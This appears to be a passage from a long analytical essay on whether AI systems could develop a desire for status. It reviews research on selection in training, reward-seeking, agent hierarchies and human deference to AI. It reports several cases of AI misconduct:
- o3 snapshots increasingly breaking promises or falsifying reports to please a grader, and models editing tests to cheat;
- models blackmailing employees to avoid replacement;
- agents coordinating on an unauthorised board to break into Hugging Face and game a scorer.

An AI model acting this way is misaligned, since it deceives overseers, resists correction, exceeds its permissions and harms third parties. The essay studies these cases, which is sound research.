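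Market competition does not have to favour dangerous products either. Airlines compete partly on safety, and the 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures at Pan Am that contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has far more uses and engineers understand it less well. But breeders did not need to know about DNA to produce tame animals, although some of the potatoes they bred were poisonous.

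The comparison with breeding is persuasive as long as people can see the traits they are selecting. A breeder notices when a dog bites, but someone choosing between two AI systems may notice only that one sounds more helpful. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) offers a model for this in which a family of identical agents must choose between two objectives and their users supply the rewards. All the agents face the same situation at once, and any that choose the unrewarded action leave no copies.

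Suppose the choice is between pressing on with a task and stopping to ask permission. Let p be how often people reward pressing on and f how often the agents do it. If rewarded agents always leave the same number of copies, the family grows fastest in the long run when it maximizes

p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

A family of agents grows fastest in the long run when f, the share of the time its members press on, equals p, the share of the time people reward pressing on. If p is 80% and each rewarded agent leaves two copies, a family whose members press on 80% of the time grows by about 21% per round in the long run. At 95%, it grows by only about 5%, and a family that always presses on dies out the first time people want it to ask instead. Selection therefore matches agents to what people reward, which may differ from what is good for people, so flattery will spread if people reward it.

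A capable agent might also work out which traits its breeders want and hide the rest. Boudry and Friederich answer that an agent would hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish, so deception cannot explain how it became selfish. This is a fair reply to an argument about natural selection, but it is less reassuring about AI in general, because another part of training could make an agent selfish and deception could then protect that selfishness.

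They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be very dangerous if they "went feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing power and money. Even if that doesn't happen, his argument would be stronger if selfish traits kept growing from one generation of commercial systems to the next despite developers' efforts to remove them. It would be weaker if developers reliably noticed such traits and withdrew the systems that had them.

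### Traits that spread without a reward

Selection also happens inside the training of a single model, because reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The simplest form of the Price equation, which the geneticist George Price devised to describe evolution, gives the change in a trait's average from one round to the next:

change in average trait = Cov(w, z) / average of w

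Here z measures the trait, w is the number of copies an individual leaves, and Cov(w, z) is their covariance, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more copies. A second term, left out here, covers changes during copying.

To apply this to training, imagine a model that boasts in half of its answers. The grader, the automated process that scores answers, checks only whether they are correct. Suppose 60% of the boastful answers are correct, compared with 40% of the modest ones, and the next round copies only correct answers. The covariance is 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05 and the average of w is 0.5, so the share of boastful answers rises by 0.05/0.5, or 10 percentage points, to 60%, even though the grader did not score boasting.

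*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports this effect in a small simulated system. The reward depended only on an action's quality, but some actions also had a trait that was correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, and the Price equation tracked these changes closely. The trait could not spread if no action had it at the start.

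An interest in rank could spread in the same way. If agents that take charge of a team finish more tasks, training might favour taking charge even though nobody meant to reward it. Training would discourage taking charge if bossy agents cause arguments and delays. The equation describes only what agents do, so an agent could learn to take charge without wanting to be in charge.

### Learning to please the grader

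During reinforcement learning, a model may learn to do the task well, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards and provide that, a tendency AI researchers call reward-seeking. The two produce the same behaviour when the grader rewards exactly what the developers intended.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tried to separate the two by changing what models believed about their graders. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. One copy learned that the grader preferred one style of computer code and that users preferred another. The other copy learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and measured the difference:

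gap = (rate of style A when the grader prefers A and users prefer B) − (rate of style A when the grader prefers B and users prefer A)

A positive gap means the model sided with the grader. The researchers needed the second authority because, in early trials, models that learned about only one authority's taste often assumed the others shared it, so a model might have followed the grader's taste to help users. They put the beliefs into documents instead of the prompt partly because a capable model might recognise an instruction about graders as a test.

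The researchers chose trivial styles, such as single or double quotation marks. To check the method, they first trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right authority, although the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

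They then applied it to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that developed its abilities without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later snapshots sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, whether the rival authority was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. Their choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed much less. This suggests that o3 became more sensitive to graders in particular, not to authority in general. The trend toward siding with the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

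Another experiment had higher stakes. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then could finish its task only by breaking the promise. Some copies had learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and others had learned the reverse:

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
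|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The early snapshot's odds of breaking a promise roughly doubled when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, while the late snapshot's odds rose by a factor of about 68. The late snapshot was more honest than the early one when it believed honesty would score well, so an honesty test could have made it look like an improvement. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports.

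Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that led them to cheat by editing the tests that checked their code. On short programming tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 for the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, it rose from 2 to 15 points.

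The o3 results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking, but they come from one training run and mostly short tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a LessWrong post from December, reports that the same method did not reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after this kind of training. Olmo may not have become a reward-seeker, but poorly chosen documents could also have hidden the effect, a risk Højmark and colleagues had warned about when testing a new model. Nobody can say how typical o3 is until someone repeats the experiment on other large training runs.

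### Why varied training may matter

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which pressures during training make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several reinforcement learning set-ups and models. *Physics of RL* proposes, based on a mathematical toy model, that variety in the training tasks is one such pressure and makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

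A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a model has two equally successful methods for each kind of task. The first is a trick that works only on that kind and starts with a weight of 99. The second, working out what the grader wants, works on every task but starts with a weight of 1. Each round of training doubles the weight of every method that works on that round's task. After ten rounds on one kind of task, the ratio is still 99 to 1. If the ten rounds cover ten different kinds of task, each trick doubles once, to 198, while the general method doubles ten times, to 1,024. The model would then use the general method about 84% of the time.

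In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough extra variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant by the end, even if it is rarer at the start.

The example with invented numbers omits an important competing motive, to do what the user intends. That motive also works on a wide range of tasks, as long as the grader rewards it, so it should spread for the same reason. Varied tasks alone may therefore favour general motives over narrow tricks without favouring a motive to please the grader over one to serve the user. The motive to please the grader gains an advantage when the grader's scores differ from what users want.

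### How approval-seeking differs from seeking esteem

Reward-seeking resembles trying to win someone's good opinion, because in both cases behaviour depends on who is judging. A student who wants to impress an examiner learns the examiner's tastes, and may write something different for another examiner or for nobody. Likewise, the prestige-motivated leaders in Maner's experiments abandoned their own first choice only when followers could see the decision.

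But esteem has to come from someone. Schoen, one of Højmark's co-authors, agrees in an online comment that the grader in a model's reasoning is not an actual human who might approve or disapprove. The grader doesn't seem to be another human authority either, since models doing programming tasks sometimes search their files for a literal grading program.

Unlike a high rank, a high score also need not come at anyone else's expense. Some training methods score each answer against other attempts at the same question, but the model need not know about those attempts, and a good answer earns no reputation that carries over to the next question. A person's prestige lasts much longer and affects how people treat them on other occasions.

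An experiment could test for a desire for rank by offering an agent a choice between two outcomes. In the first, it scores 80 and the other agents score 90. In the second, it scores 70 and they score 50. An agent that wants only a high score should choose the first, while one that cares enough about rank should choose the second. Højmark's experiments did not include such a choice, so they provide no direct evidence of a desire for rank.

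A model could also seek reward as a means to something else. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that seeks the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to avoid modification or gain influence later. Their method cannot distinguish the two while the grader is watching. The difference would matter most once graders lost control over the model, because the second kind would have no further reason to seek their approval.

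Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests why training might favour the first kind. A model with a hidden long-term goal needs some extra reasoning to check whether pleasing the grader still serves that goal. If the answer during training is always yes, this reasoning is unnecessary and may disappear. This is plausible but speculative, since training does not reliably remove everything a model doesn't need.

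### Learning from people who want status

Human writing is full of promotions, rivalries, snubs and revenge, so a base model can portray people who want status, as in the story of David's lukewarm reference for Linda. But a model can portray a motive without having it, just as an actor can play Macbeth without wanting to be king.

The motive becomes a practical concern if the assistant character that users talk to keeps it. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* describes how this could happen. The training that shapes this character fixes some qualities, such as helpfulness, more firmly than others, and reinforcement learning can then change the character. A competitive streak might survive because nobody tested for it, or grow because it happened to coincide with high scores.

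This would also supply the initial examples of the trait that the trait-hitchhiking simulation needed. Reinforcement learning cannot strengthen status-seeking that a model never displays, but a model that has learned from human writing is likely to display some.

The recent evidence about models taking on motives is indirect. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied a version of Google's Gemini trained on example answers written by another model, its "teacher". The trained model had three unwanted traits: it expressed negative emotions, got confused about the date and resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test. The date confusion and blackmail came largely from the teacher. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed these two traits, but leaving those prompts out of training did not. The choice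 of teacher had less effect on the negative emotion.

These findings suggest that a model can pick up dispositions from whoever wrote its examples, in ways that are hard to trace to particular examples. They do not show that it picks up motives, because date confusion is a mistake and blackmail is a strategy that could serve many goals. The teacher was also a single model, whereas pre-training text comes from millions of people with different attitudes to rank. That text includes modest heroes, contented hermits and much mockery of social climbers, so imitation alone does not favour status-seeking.

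If the desire for status came from a character the model was playing, it should weaken when the model plays someone with no interest in rank. If it persisted across very different characters, reinforcement learning or instrumental reasons would be more likely explanations. Researchers could also train two models on the same text, but remove stories of rivalry from one model's copy. Engels and Nanda's results suggest caution with such a test, because a trait may survive after researchers remove the obvious examples of it.

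### What the human desire for status suggests

Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but it didn't make most people want as many descendants as possible. They use contraception, for example. AI researchers often cite this to show that a process can select for one thing and produce agents that want something else.

Evolution may have come closer to instilling an abstract goal in the case of status. People plan over many years to gain prestige, and they seek it in places that did not exist when their ancestors evolved, such as internet forums whose members never see each other's faces. The signs of prestige vary widely between cultures, so people can't just be responding to a fixed list of sights and sounds. If evolution could produce a lasting desire for something so abstract, training might do the same, whether or not developers intended it.

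One objection is that "status" is vague enough to fit almost anything. Some people spend thousands of hours improving a video game character or following a pop star, and an observer can describe both as status-seeking afterwards. Another objection is that humans may have ended up with various social desires and then used the word "status" for whatever those desires had in common. If people wanted status itself, learning that grooming can signal rank among monkeys might make them want strangers to groom them, but it doesn't.

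The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that evolution gave people a desire for status as such. A boy might want to sit with the popular children at lunch and dream of being a film star at dinner without connecting the two. In 2025 Byrnes proposed that the brain has an innate "approval reward", which people feel when somebody else, especially a friend or an idol, feels positively while thinking about or dealing with them. Learning then extends the reward to similar situations, such as praise online. Byrnes has also suggested a separate drive to feel feared. If both exist, prestige and dominance would partly come from different rewards.

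This account explains how people can pursue very different kinds of prestige without an inborn concept of status. But people seek prestige so consistently across settings that some may have learned a general concept of it and started using it to plan. The account is hard to test from behaviour alone, because almost any ambition could involve imagined approval. Stronger evidence would come from finding the brain circuits that produce the reward and showing that they respond to other people's feelings.

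If Byrnes is right, the closest parallel in AI is reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the score reflects what people like. But the model receives a score instead of sensing how anyone feels, and it usually stops learning from such scores once training ends, while people feel approval throughout their lives. The grader in Højmark's documents was an automated program that scored code, so o3's growing attention to graders did not depend on anyone's admiration.

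## Rank, deference and coercion among AI agents

Researchers have begun to study how AI agents treat each other in groups. The results are easy to misread because several different behaviors can look like an interest in status. An agent may respond to a rank it has been given, a group may settle into a hierarchy that nobody planned, or an agent may seek status by acting to raise its own rank.

### A pecking order without a reward for rank

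Simple game-playing agents can form a dominance hierarchy even if nothing in their training rewards rank. In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) trained groups of six agents, each with its own neural network, on Chicken, the hawk-dove game in which the harm from injury exceeds the value of the prize. In each episode, the agents played in random pairs, each choosing hawk or dove. An agent saw only its opponent's ID number, not other pairs' games or anyone's rank, and its only reward was its own payoff.

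The researchers measured aggressiveness as the share of games in which an agent plays hawk. Agent i is dominant over agent j if, in the games between the two of them,

g_i − g_j > η

Here g_i and g_j are the two agents' aggressiveness and η is a threshold between 0 and 1. If one agent plays hawk in 95% of their games and the other in 5%, the difference is 0.9, which indicates strong dominance. If both play hawk half the time, the difference is zero, no matter how often they fight.

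The researchers trained 300 groups, which settled into 248 different hierarchies. Only 17 of these contained a cycle, in which A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A. Six agents form 15 pairs, so dominance could run in 2^15 = 32,768 ways. Only 720 of these (about 2%) form a straight line from top to bottom, so chance does not explain why most of the hierarchies were linear. One plausible reason is that each agent used a single network for all its opponents, so learning to play hawk against one would make it more likely to play hawk against the next, much like the winner effect in animals.

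Luck seems to have decided which agent ranked first. If all 720 linear orders were equally likely, 300 groups would produce about 245 different ones on average, which is close to the number the researchers found.

A hierarchy like this prevents fighting within the group but leaves some members worse off. With the values used earlier, a prize of 2 and an injury loss of 10, a strict hierarchy gives agents an average of 1 per encounter, compared with 0.8 in the stable mix of hawks and doves. The top agent earns 2 and the bottom agent earns nothing. The bottom agent still has no reason to rebel, because it would lose an average of 4 per encounter by playing hawk against opponents that always play hawk.

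The dominance relationships also depended on the agents recognising each other. The more of the identifying numbers the researchers replaced with random ones, the weaker the relationships became.

A hierarchy could outlive most of the agents that formed it. The researchers put two experienced agents in a group with four untrained ones, and each newcomer took the number of the agent it replaced. The newcomers' relationships with each other matched the old hierarchy with a median accuracy of 80%, where guessing would give 50%.

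A simple mechanism could explain most of this. The experienced agents keep yielding to agents with some numbers and playing hawk against agents with others, so newcomers learn to be bold or timid from how they are treated. They would thus inherit rank from their numbers, much as a young hyena inherits it from its mother. This treatment settles the order between two newcomers only if an experienced agent ranks between them, which happens half the time. If luck decided the remaining pairs, the match would average 75%.

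This shows that a dominance hierarchy can emerge without any agent pursuing rank, because these agents had no information about rank. Rachum and colleagues also point out that higher rank always earned more points in their game, so an agent that wanted rank would have behaved the same way as one that wanted points.

The researchers also compared groups of 12 agents with groups of 12 male mice. Among both agents and mice, the top and bottom ranks were the least likely to be part of a cycle. But the researchers chose the learning rate that made the agents most similar to the mice, so the resemblance is weak evidence of a shared cause.

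They suggest two changes that would make the experiment more informative about motives. High rank could carry disadvantages, as it often does for animals, and the agents could take into account how their opponents learn. Such an agent might behave aggressively early so that others learn to yield to it, which would be much closer to pursuing rank. Several experiments from 2026 instead use language models, which have learned from a great deal of human writing about rank.

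### Senior and junior labels

Language models sometimes defer to a partner they are told is senior. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026), a master's thesis at Columbia University, adapts a 1972 experiment in which Air Force personnel judged whether patterns of rectangles contained more black or white. The personnel deferred more to a partner they believed was an officer, although military rank was irrelevant to the task.

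In Barkett's version, two models separately rated the tone of a film review from 0 to 1. They then read a description of each other, saw both ratings and could change their own. A model deferred if it moved its rating towards its partner's. Each condition had about 500 pairs, and the labels in the table are in the same order as the models:

| Models | Labels | First model deferred | Second model deferred |
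|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano | Senior, junior | 24% | 59% |
| Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano | Equal | 43% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | Senior, junior | 37% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | Equal | 76% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | None | 76% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | Junior, senior | 77% | 74% |

The labels clearly affected deference when the two models were identical. But when the weaker model, GPT-3.5-turbo, got the senior label, both models deferred about 75% of the time, as they did without labels.

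Barkett's conclusion that differences in capability outweigh status does not fit the figures well. If capability decided who deferred, the weaker model should have deferred much more than the stronger one when their labels were equal, but the two rates were almost the same. The introductions also gave a partner's credentials but did not identify the model, so the models had little basis for judging each other's ability.

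A simpler explanation is that two different models probably disagree more often than two copies of the same model do. A model can defer only when its partner's rating differs from its own, so mixed pairs would have more chances to defer, whatever their abilities. The labels may also have had no effect on GPT-3.5-turbo, since it deferred between 74% and 78% of the time in every condition.

The wording of the labels made a large difference. In a pilot study, Barkett gave the models only descriptions of each other's credentials and expertise, and the gap in deference was 6 percentage points, which could easily have been chance. When Barkett then called one model a "senior expert and team leader" and the other a "junior trainee", and stated whose judgement should take precedence, the gap rose to 35 points. The models seem to have been following an instruction more than reacting to a partner's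 standing, as Barkett also suggests. The Air Force personnel, by contrast, deferred to officers without being told to.

This experiment shows models responding to an assigned rank, which is different from seeking status. They had no opportunity to seek it, because each pair met only once and a model could object to being the junior only through its choice of number. Both models were also small or old by late 2026 standards, so more capable agents may respond differently.

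When GPT-4.1-nano worked with the other model, the senior label cut its deference from 76% to 37%. An agent put in charge may therefore become less likely to change its answers. Barkett measured only deference, not whether the final ratings were accurate, so the lower deference could have been helpful or harmful.

### Which agents become central

*Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) let agents decide how much to communicate with each other, whereas the models in Barkett's experiment could not choose their partners. Each network began with four agents and grew over 100 steps. Every agent held only part of the evidence needed to answer a question, so they had to share what they knew. One agent wrote a pitch asking another to collaborate, and the other decided how much text, discussion and reasoning effort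 to grant it.

The researchers compared two types of agent in each network. They measured each type's influence by dividing the communication it sent by the communication it received. When they paired a stronger and a weaker model from the same family, such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, the stronger one usually became more central. This resembles prestige because the agents freely gave more attention to the more capable model.

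Assigned roles could reverse the pattern. Explainers became more central than verifiers, even when both were the same model. The same was true of proponents over opponents in debates, and of "comprehensive" analysts over "selective" ones. These roles generally kept their advantage even when the weaker model held them. In debates, for example, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite became more central than the stronger Gemini-3.5-Flash. Zhang and Krishnamurthy call this a glass ceiling. But an explainer's job is to send information and a verifier's is to check what others send, so explainers might score higher anyway on a measure that rewards sending.

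The set-up also built in some of the hierarchy. A program chose which agents would meet, and it favoured types that had already attracted more communication. When it picked an agent to receive a pitch, the chance that it picked one of type R was

(D_R + δN_R) / (D + δN)

D_R is the communication that type R has received so far, D is the total, N_R is the number of R agents and N is the number of all agents. The constant δ gives less prominent agents some chance of selection. Suppose 10 of 20 agents are type R, they have received 80 of 120 units of communication, and δ is 1. The program then picks an R agent 90/140 = 64% of the time, although only half the agents are type R. Zhang and Krishnamurthy defend this rule by arguing that real agents cannot see the whole network either.

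Even so, which type gained the advantage depended on which type the agents preferred to communicate with. The program's rule added to that preference but did not decide which type it favored. In the researchers' mathematical model, if certain conditions hold, each type's share of the communication approaches a fixed value however the network starts, so an early lead fades, unlike Ben's lead over Ana in the copying example.

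The prompts also influenced this preference. They named each agent's model and role, so an agent could favour GPT-4.1 by reputation without judging its contribution. They told agents to consider how persuasive and confident a pitch was, which may reward a weaker model for sounding confident.

After the networks formed, the researchers let the agents exchange information for five rounds. Correct answers spread when the central agents were reliable, and false claims spread when they were not. Reducing communication from explainers to verifiers modestly improved accuracy in a network with less reliable central agents, but lowered it in one with more reliable central agents.

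The researchers partly built in the order that emerged in these networks. The agents competed for attention only because their prompts told them to write a convincing paragraph, so this is little evidence that they seek attention or rank for its own sake.

### Authority in a simulated village

Some agents can gain lasting influence over others even if nobody gives them a title. *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a village of 18 agents for 30 rounds. Two families had six members each, and the other six agents had no family. In every round, agents made speeches and proposed how they and others should divide their work among three goods. Each agent then decided how to divide its own work, and each community pooled and shared what its members produced.

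The researchers measured an agent's authority by how closely other agents' decisions matched its proposals. Authority remained unequal throughout the simulation. Agents that made more proposals had more authority (standardised coefficient of about 0.8). Past earnings and the complexity of an agent's speeches had no reliable effect. This suggests that agents gained influence by setting the agenda.

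The measure exaggerates the link between proposals and authority. An agent that makes no proposals to others gets an authority score of zero by definition, so scores must rise with proposals to some extent. An agent also scores highly if it proposes what another was going to do anyway. Most agents soon specialised, so an agent could raise its score without influencing anybody by telling a specialist to carry on as before.

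The prompts also told agents to think about status. Every agent rated the others' actions on five scales, including how much respect an action showed and how much it was an attempt to command or submit. Another prompt described the agent as strategic and referred to its allies and adversaries. When Ji and colleagues removed the parts of the system that dealt with emotion, moral judgement and social identity, average authority fell by 70% with DeepSeek-V3 and by 39% with Gemini-2.5-flash-lite. Agents still specialised about as much as before.

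The researchers take this as evidence that the social order came from their design and not from habits the models already had. That conclusion is reasonable, but it makes the village weak evidence about what agents do without such prompts. The village shows that an order emerged among agents instructed to pay attention to status, but not that any of them wanted more status. The exact figures also need checking, because the paper gives identical results for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini on several measures, to three decimal places.

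### Threats and a break-in

None of these experiments gave an agent a way to coerce people, but tests that Anthropic reported in 2025 did. Models from several developers worked as agents in fictional companies. When the company planned to replace them, or its aims conflicted with the goal they had been given, some of them threatened to reveal an employee's damaging secret. Such blackmail is a dominance strategy that relies on private information rather than physical strength.

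The models seemed to be trying to stay in operation or keep pursuing a goal, much as the coffee robot had a reason to disable its switch. These aims had little to do with rank. Anthropic had designed the scenarios to leave few good alternatives, and said at the time that it had not seen such behaviour in real use. The models could not gain a higher position by making threats, so the tests could not show whether they would make threats for that purpose.

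A much larger incident, outside a fictional setting, occurred in July 2026, when a group of OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research.

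About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 took part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Summarizing the findings, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheating.

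The investigators concluded that the agents' main motive was to understand how the scoring system worked. That motive is closer to the reward-seeking that training can produce than to a desire for rank. The agents' behavior is also a fairly clear case of power-seeking, because they gained access to other people's computers as a means to something else. It was not dominance, since nobody had to defer to them.

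Even the agents' interest in scores may have been a means to an end. A reader commenting on an investigator's post on the blog Planned Obsolescence suggests that the agents may just have been trying very hard to complete their task. Communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator could all have helped them do that. The agents' messages may not be enough to settle the question, because about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, according to noze.

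Researchers could still use the message board to study rank. They could check whether a few agents' suggestions spread much further than others', and whether those agents had been right more often. This would show whether something like prestige had emerged, but not whether the influential agents had wanted influence, since an agent may post a useful method only because sharing it helps with the task.

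The evidence so far does not suggest that AI agents desire rank. This is only weak evidence that they lack such a desire, because these experiments were not designed to detect it and investigators cannot vary the conditions of an incident after it has happened.

### How to test for a desire for rank

To find out whether an agent wants a high position for its own sake, researchers would need to separate the position from its benefits.

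Suppose a team of agents works on programming tasks for many rounds, and one of them can be the coordinator. Before each round, the agent being tested can give up some of its points to get the position. The researchers vary two things independently. The coordinator may or may not get extra computing time, which helps it score points. The other agents may or may not treat it as higher-ranking, for example by yielding to it over trivial matters such as what to name a file. The most the agent is willing to pay would then be roughly

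bid = bT + cR

T is 1 if the position comes with extra computing time and 0 if not, and R is 1 if it comes with rank and 0 if not. The number b is what the computing time is worth to the agent, and c is what it will pay for rank alone. If b is 10 points and an agent with a desire for rank has a c of 3, the bids would be:

| What the coordinator gets | Agent that wants only points | Agent that also wants rank |
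|---|---|---|
| Computing time and rank | 10 | 13 |
| Computing time only | 10 | 10 |
| Rank only | 0 | 3 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The two agents behave identically when only computing time is at stake, and both bid a lot when computing time comes with rank. Researchers who offered only an ordinary leadership position could therefore easily mistake one agent for the other. The difference is also small enough to miss. If bids within a condition have a standard deviation of 10 points, researchers would need about 175 bids per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference.

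An agent might have other reasons to bid for rank alone. It might expect the others' deference to become useful later. The most informative bids would therefore come just before the last round, after the agent had seen that winning arguments about file names never affected its score. The agent might also think the grader likes agents that take charge, which researchers could test by teaching copies of the agent different things about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues did. Or it might bid for almost anything it is offered, in which case it should bid just as much for a meaningless badge that the other agents ignore.

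The prompts should not mention status or tell agents to win others over, or the experiment would have the same problem as the network and village studies. To check the method, researchers should also train one copy of a model to value rank and another to value only points. If the test could not tell the two apart, finding no desire for rank in an ordinary model would be very weak evidence that it had none.

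A variation could distinguish a desire for prestige from a desire to dominate. In one version, the other agents would vote freely on whom to defer to. In another, they would defer because the coordinator could cut their computing time. An agent that bid more in the first version would seem to care whether others deferred willingly, while one that bid the same in both would seem to want deference regardless of the reason.

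Maner and Mead's experiments suggest a test of what an agent would do to keep its rank. An agent coordinating a team would learn that it might lose its position, and then that a new member was better at the task. If it wanted only a good team score, it should give the newcomer important work. If it gave the newcomer something trivial instead, even when the position brought nothing but deference, it would be sacrificing points to protect its rank. If it did so only when the position came with extra computing time, it would probably be protecting the computing time.

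## When people defer to AI systems

An AI system that never threatens anybody could still gain a lot of influence, because people may choose to follow its advice. If prestige is a better model for capable AI than dominance, such systems would gain influence this way. A doctor who accepts a chatbot's diagnosis gives it some influence over what happens to the patient, whether or not it was seeking any.

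This is more reassuring if people mainly defer to AI when it is right. Recent experiments have found that people sometimes accept wrong AI advice and sometimes reject correct advice, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls "over-reliance" and "under-reliance" respectively.

### Following wrong advice

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 participants seven short problems that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. About a third of participants worked alone. The others could consult a chatbot, which Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed to give the correct answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others.

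| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot available | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and correct | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

People consulted the chatbot on just over half of the problems. When they did, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People with access to the chatbot were also more confident in their answers than people without it (77% compared with 65%), even though it was wrong about half the time.

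The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because people often give the same wrong answers without it. Someone who would have answered "10 cents" on their own still counts as having followed the chatbot. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. If the chatbot affected only the people who consulted it, their accuracy fell by about 27 percentage points.

People also become less willing to admit that they don't know something when they can ask an AI. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people, who were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, while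 those who could ask it declined 6% of the time.

When accuracy earned no money, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly and people with AI only 9.2%. One experiment also measured confidence, which averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. In that experiment, some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. With this incentive, people with AI asked it slightly less often and got 17% right instead of 10%, but people without AI got 33% right.

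Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong, but participants had no way of knowing that. More advanced models often answered all but the hardest question correctly, so people used to good answers had some reason to trust this model. The experiments do show that people often couldn't tell from the answers that the model was unreliable.

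### Ignoring good advice

In other experiments, people reject a lot of AI advice. Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, and about two-thirds of the advice they rejected was correct. Changing how the system presented its advice affected how often people followed it, but did not help them distinguish good advice from bad.

*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) measured how far 400 people's pension choices were from an AI recommendation, before and after they received it. People who started one unit further away than others still ended about 0.93 units further away. Marcoccia and colleagues say people typically move a third of the way towards advice from other people. If everyone had done that here, the figure would have been about 0.67. Adding a rationale made no detectable difference. Ignoring the recommendation may have been reasonable, since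 people differ in how much risk they want to take.

The kind of task probably explains some of the difference between these results. People are more likely to have firm views about their own money than about a cartoon turtle. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) notes that people generally accept AI more readily for calculation and prediction than for decisions about healthcare or criminal justice.

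But people sometimes follow AI advice on personal matters. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a study that recruited 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later reported following its advice. The rate was 60% for severe problems and high-stakes recommendations, according to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*. These figures are self-reported, and some participants may already have been planning to do what the model suggested.

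### How trust in AI differs from prestige

Like the Cornish quiz groups, Shaw and Nave's participants could judge competence to some extent, since they rejected 20% of the chatbot's wrong answers and only 7% of its correct ones. But a quiz partner's errors are fairly easy to notice, while a chatbot's may be harder to notice because people can ask it about law, medicine and plumbing while knowing little about any of them.

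People may defer to an AI system partly because it is familiar, rather than because they have evidence of its skill. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot once a day for five days. Their ratings of its competence rose steadily, and so did their willingness to take its advice, but five days is hardly long enough to find out whether advice about a difficult friendship works. Every participant used a chatbot, so the study cannot rule out that people gave higher ratings as they got used to the survey.

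Human advisers can also gain influence by sounding confident, but people who know them may learn to discount that confidence. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that a fluent answer makes people feel they know enough to respond. This is plausible, but their experiments did not compare confident wording with hesitant wording. Some evidence suggests people pay attention to the quality of an argument. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rarely adopted an AI system's moral advice when the system justified it badly.

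People often decide whom to follow based on popularity, but Marcoccia's participants never learned which model they were using, so they were not relying on its reputation. They may have trusted AI in general, whereas prestige belongs to a particular person. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) adds that people can usually recognise the humans who influence them, but AI can influence them without their noticing.

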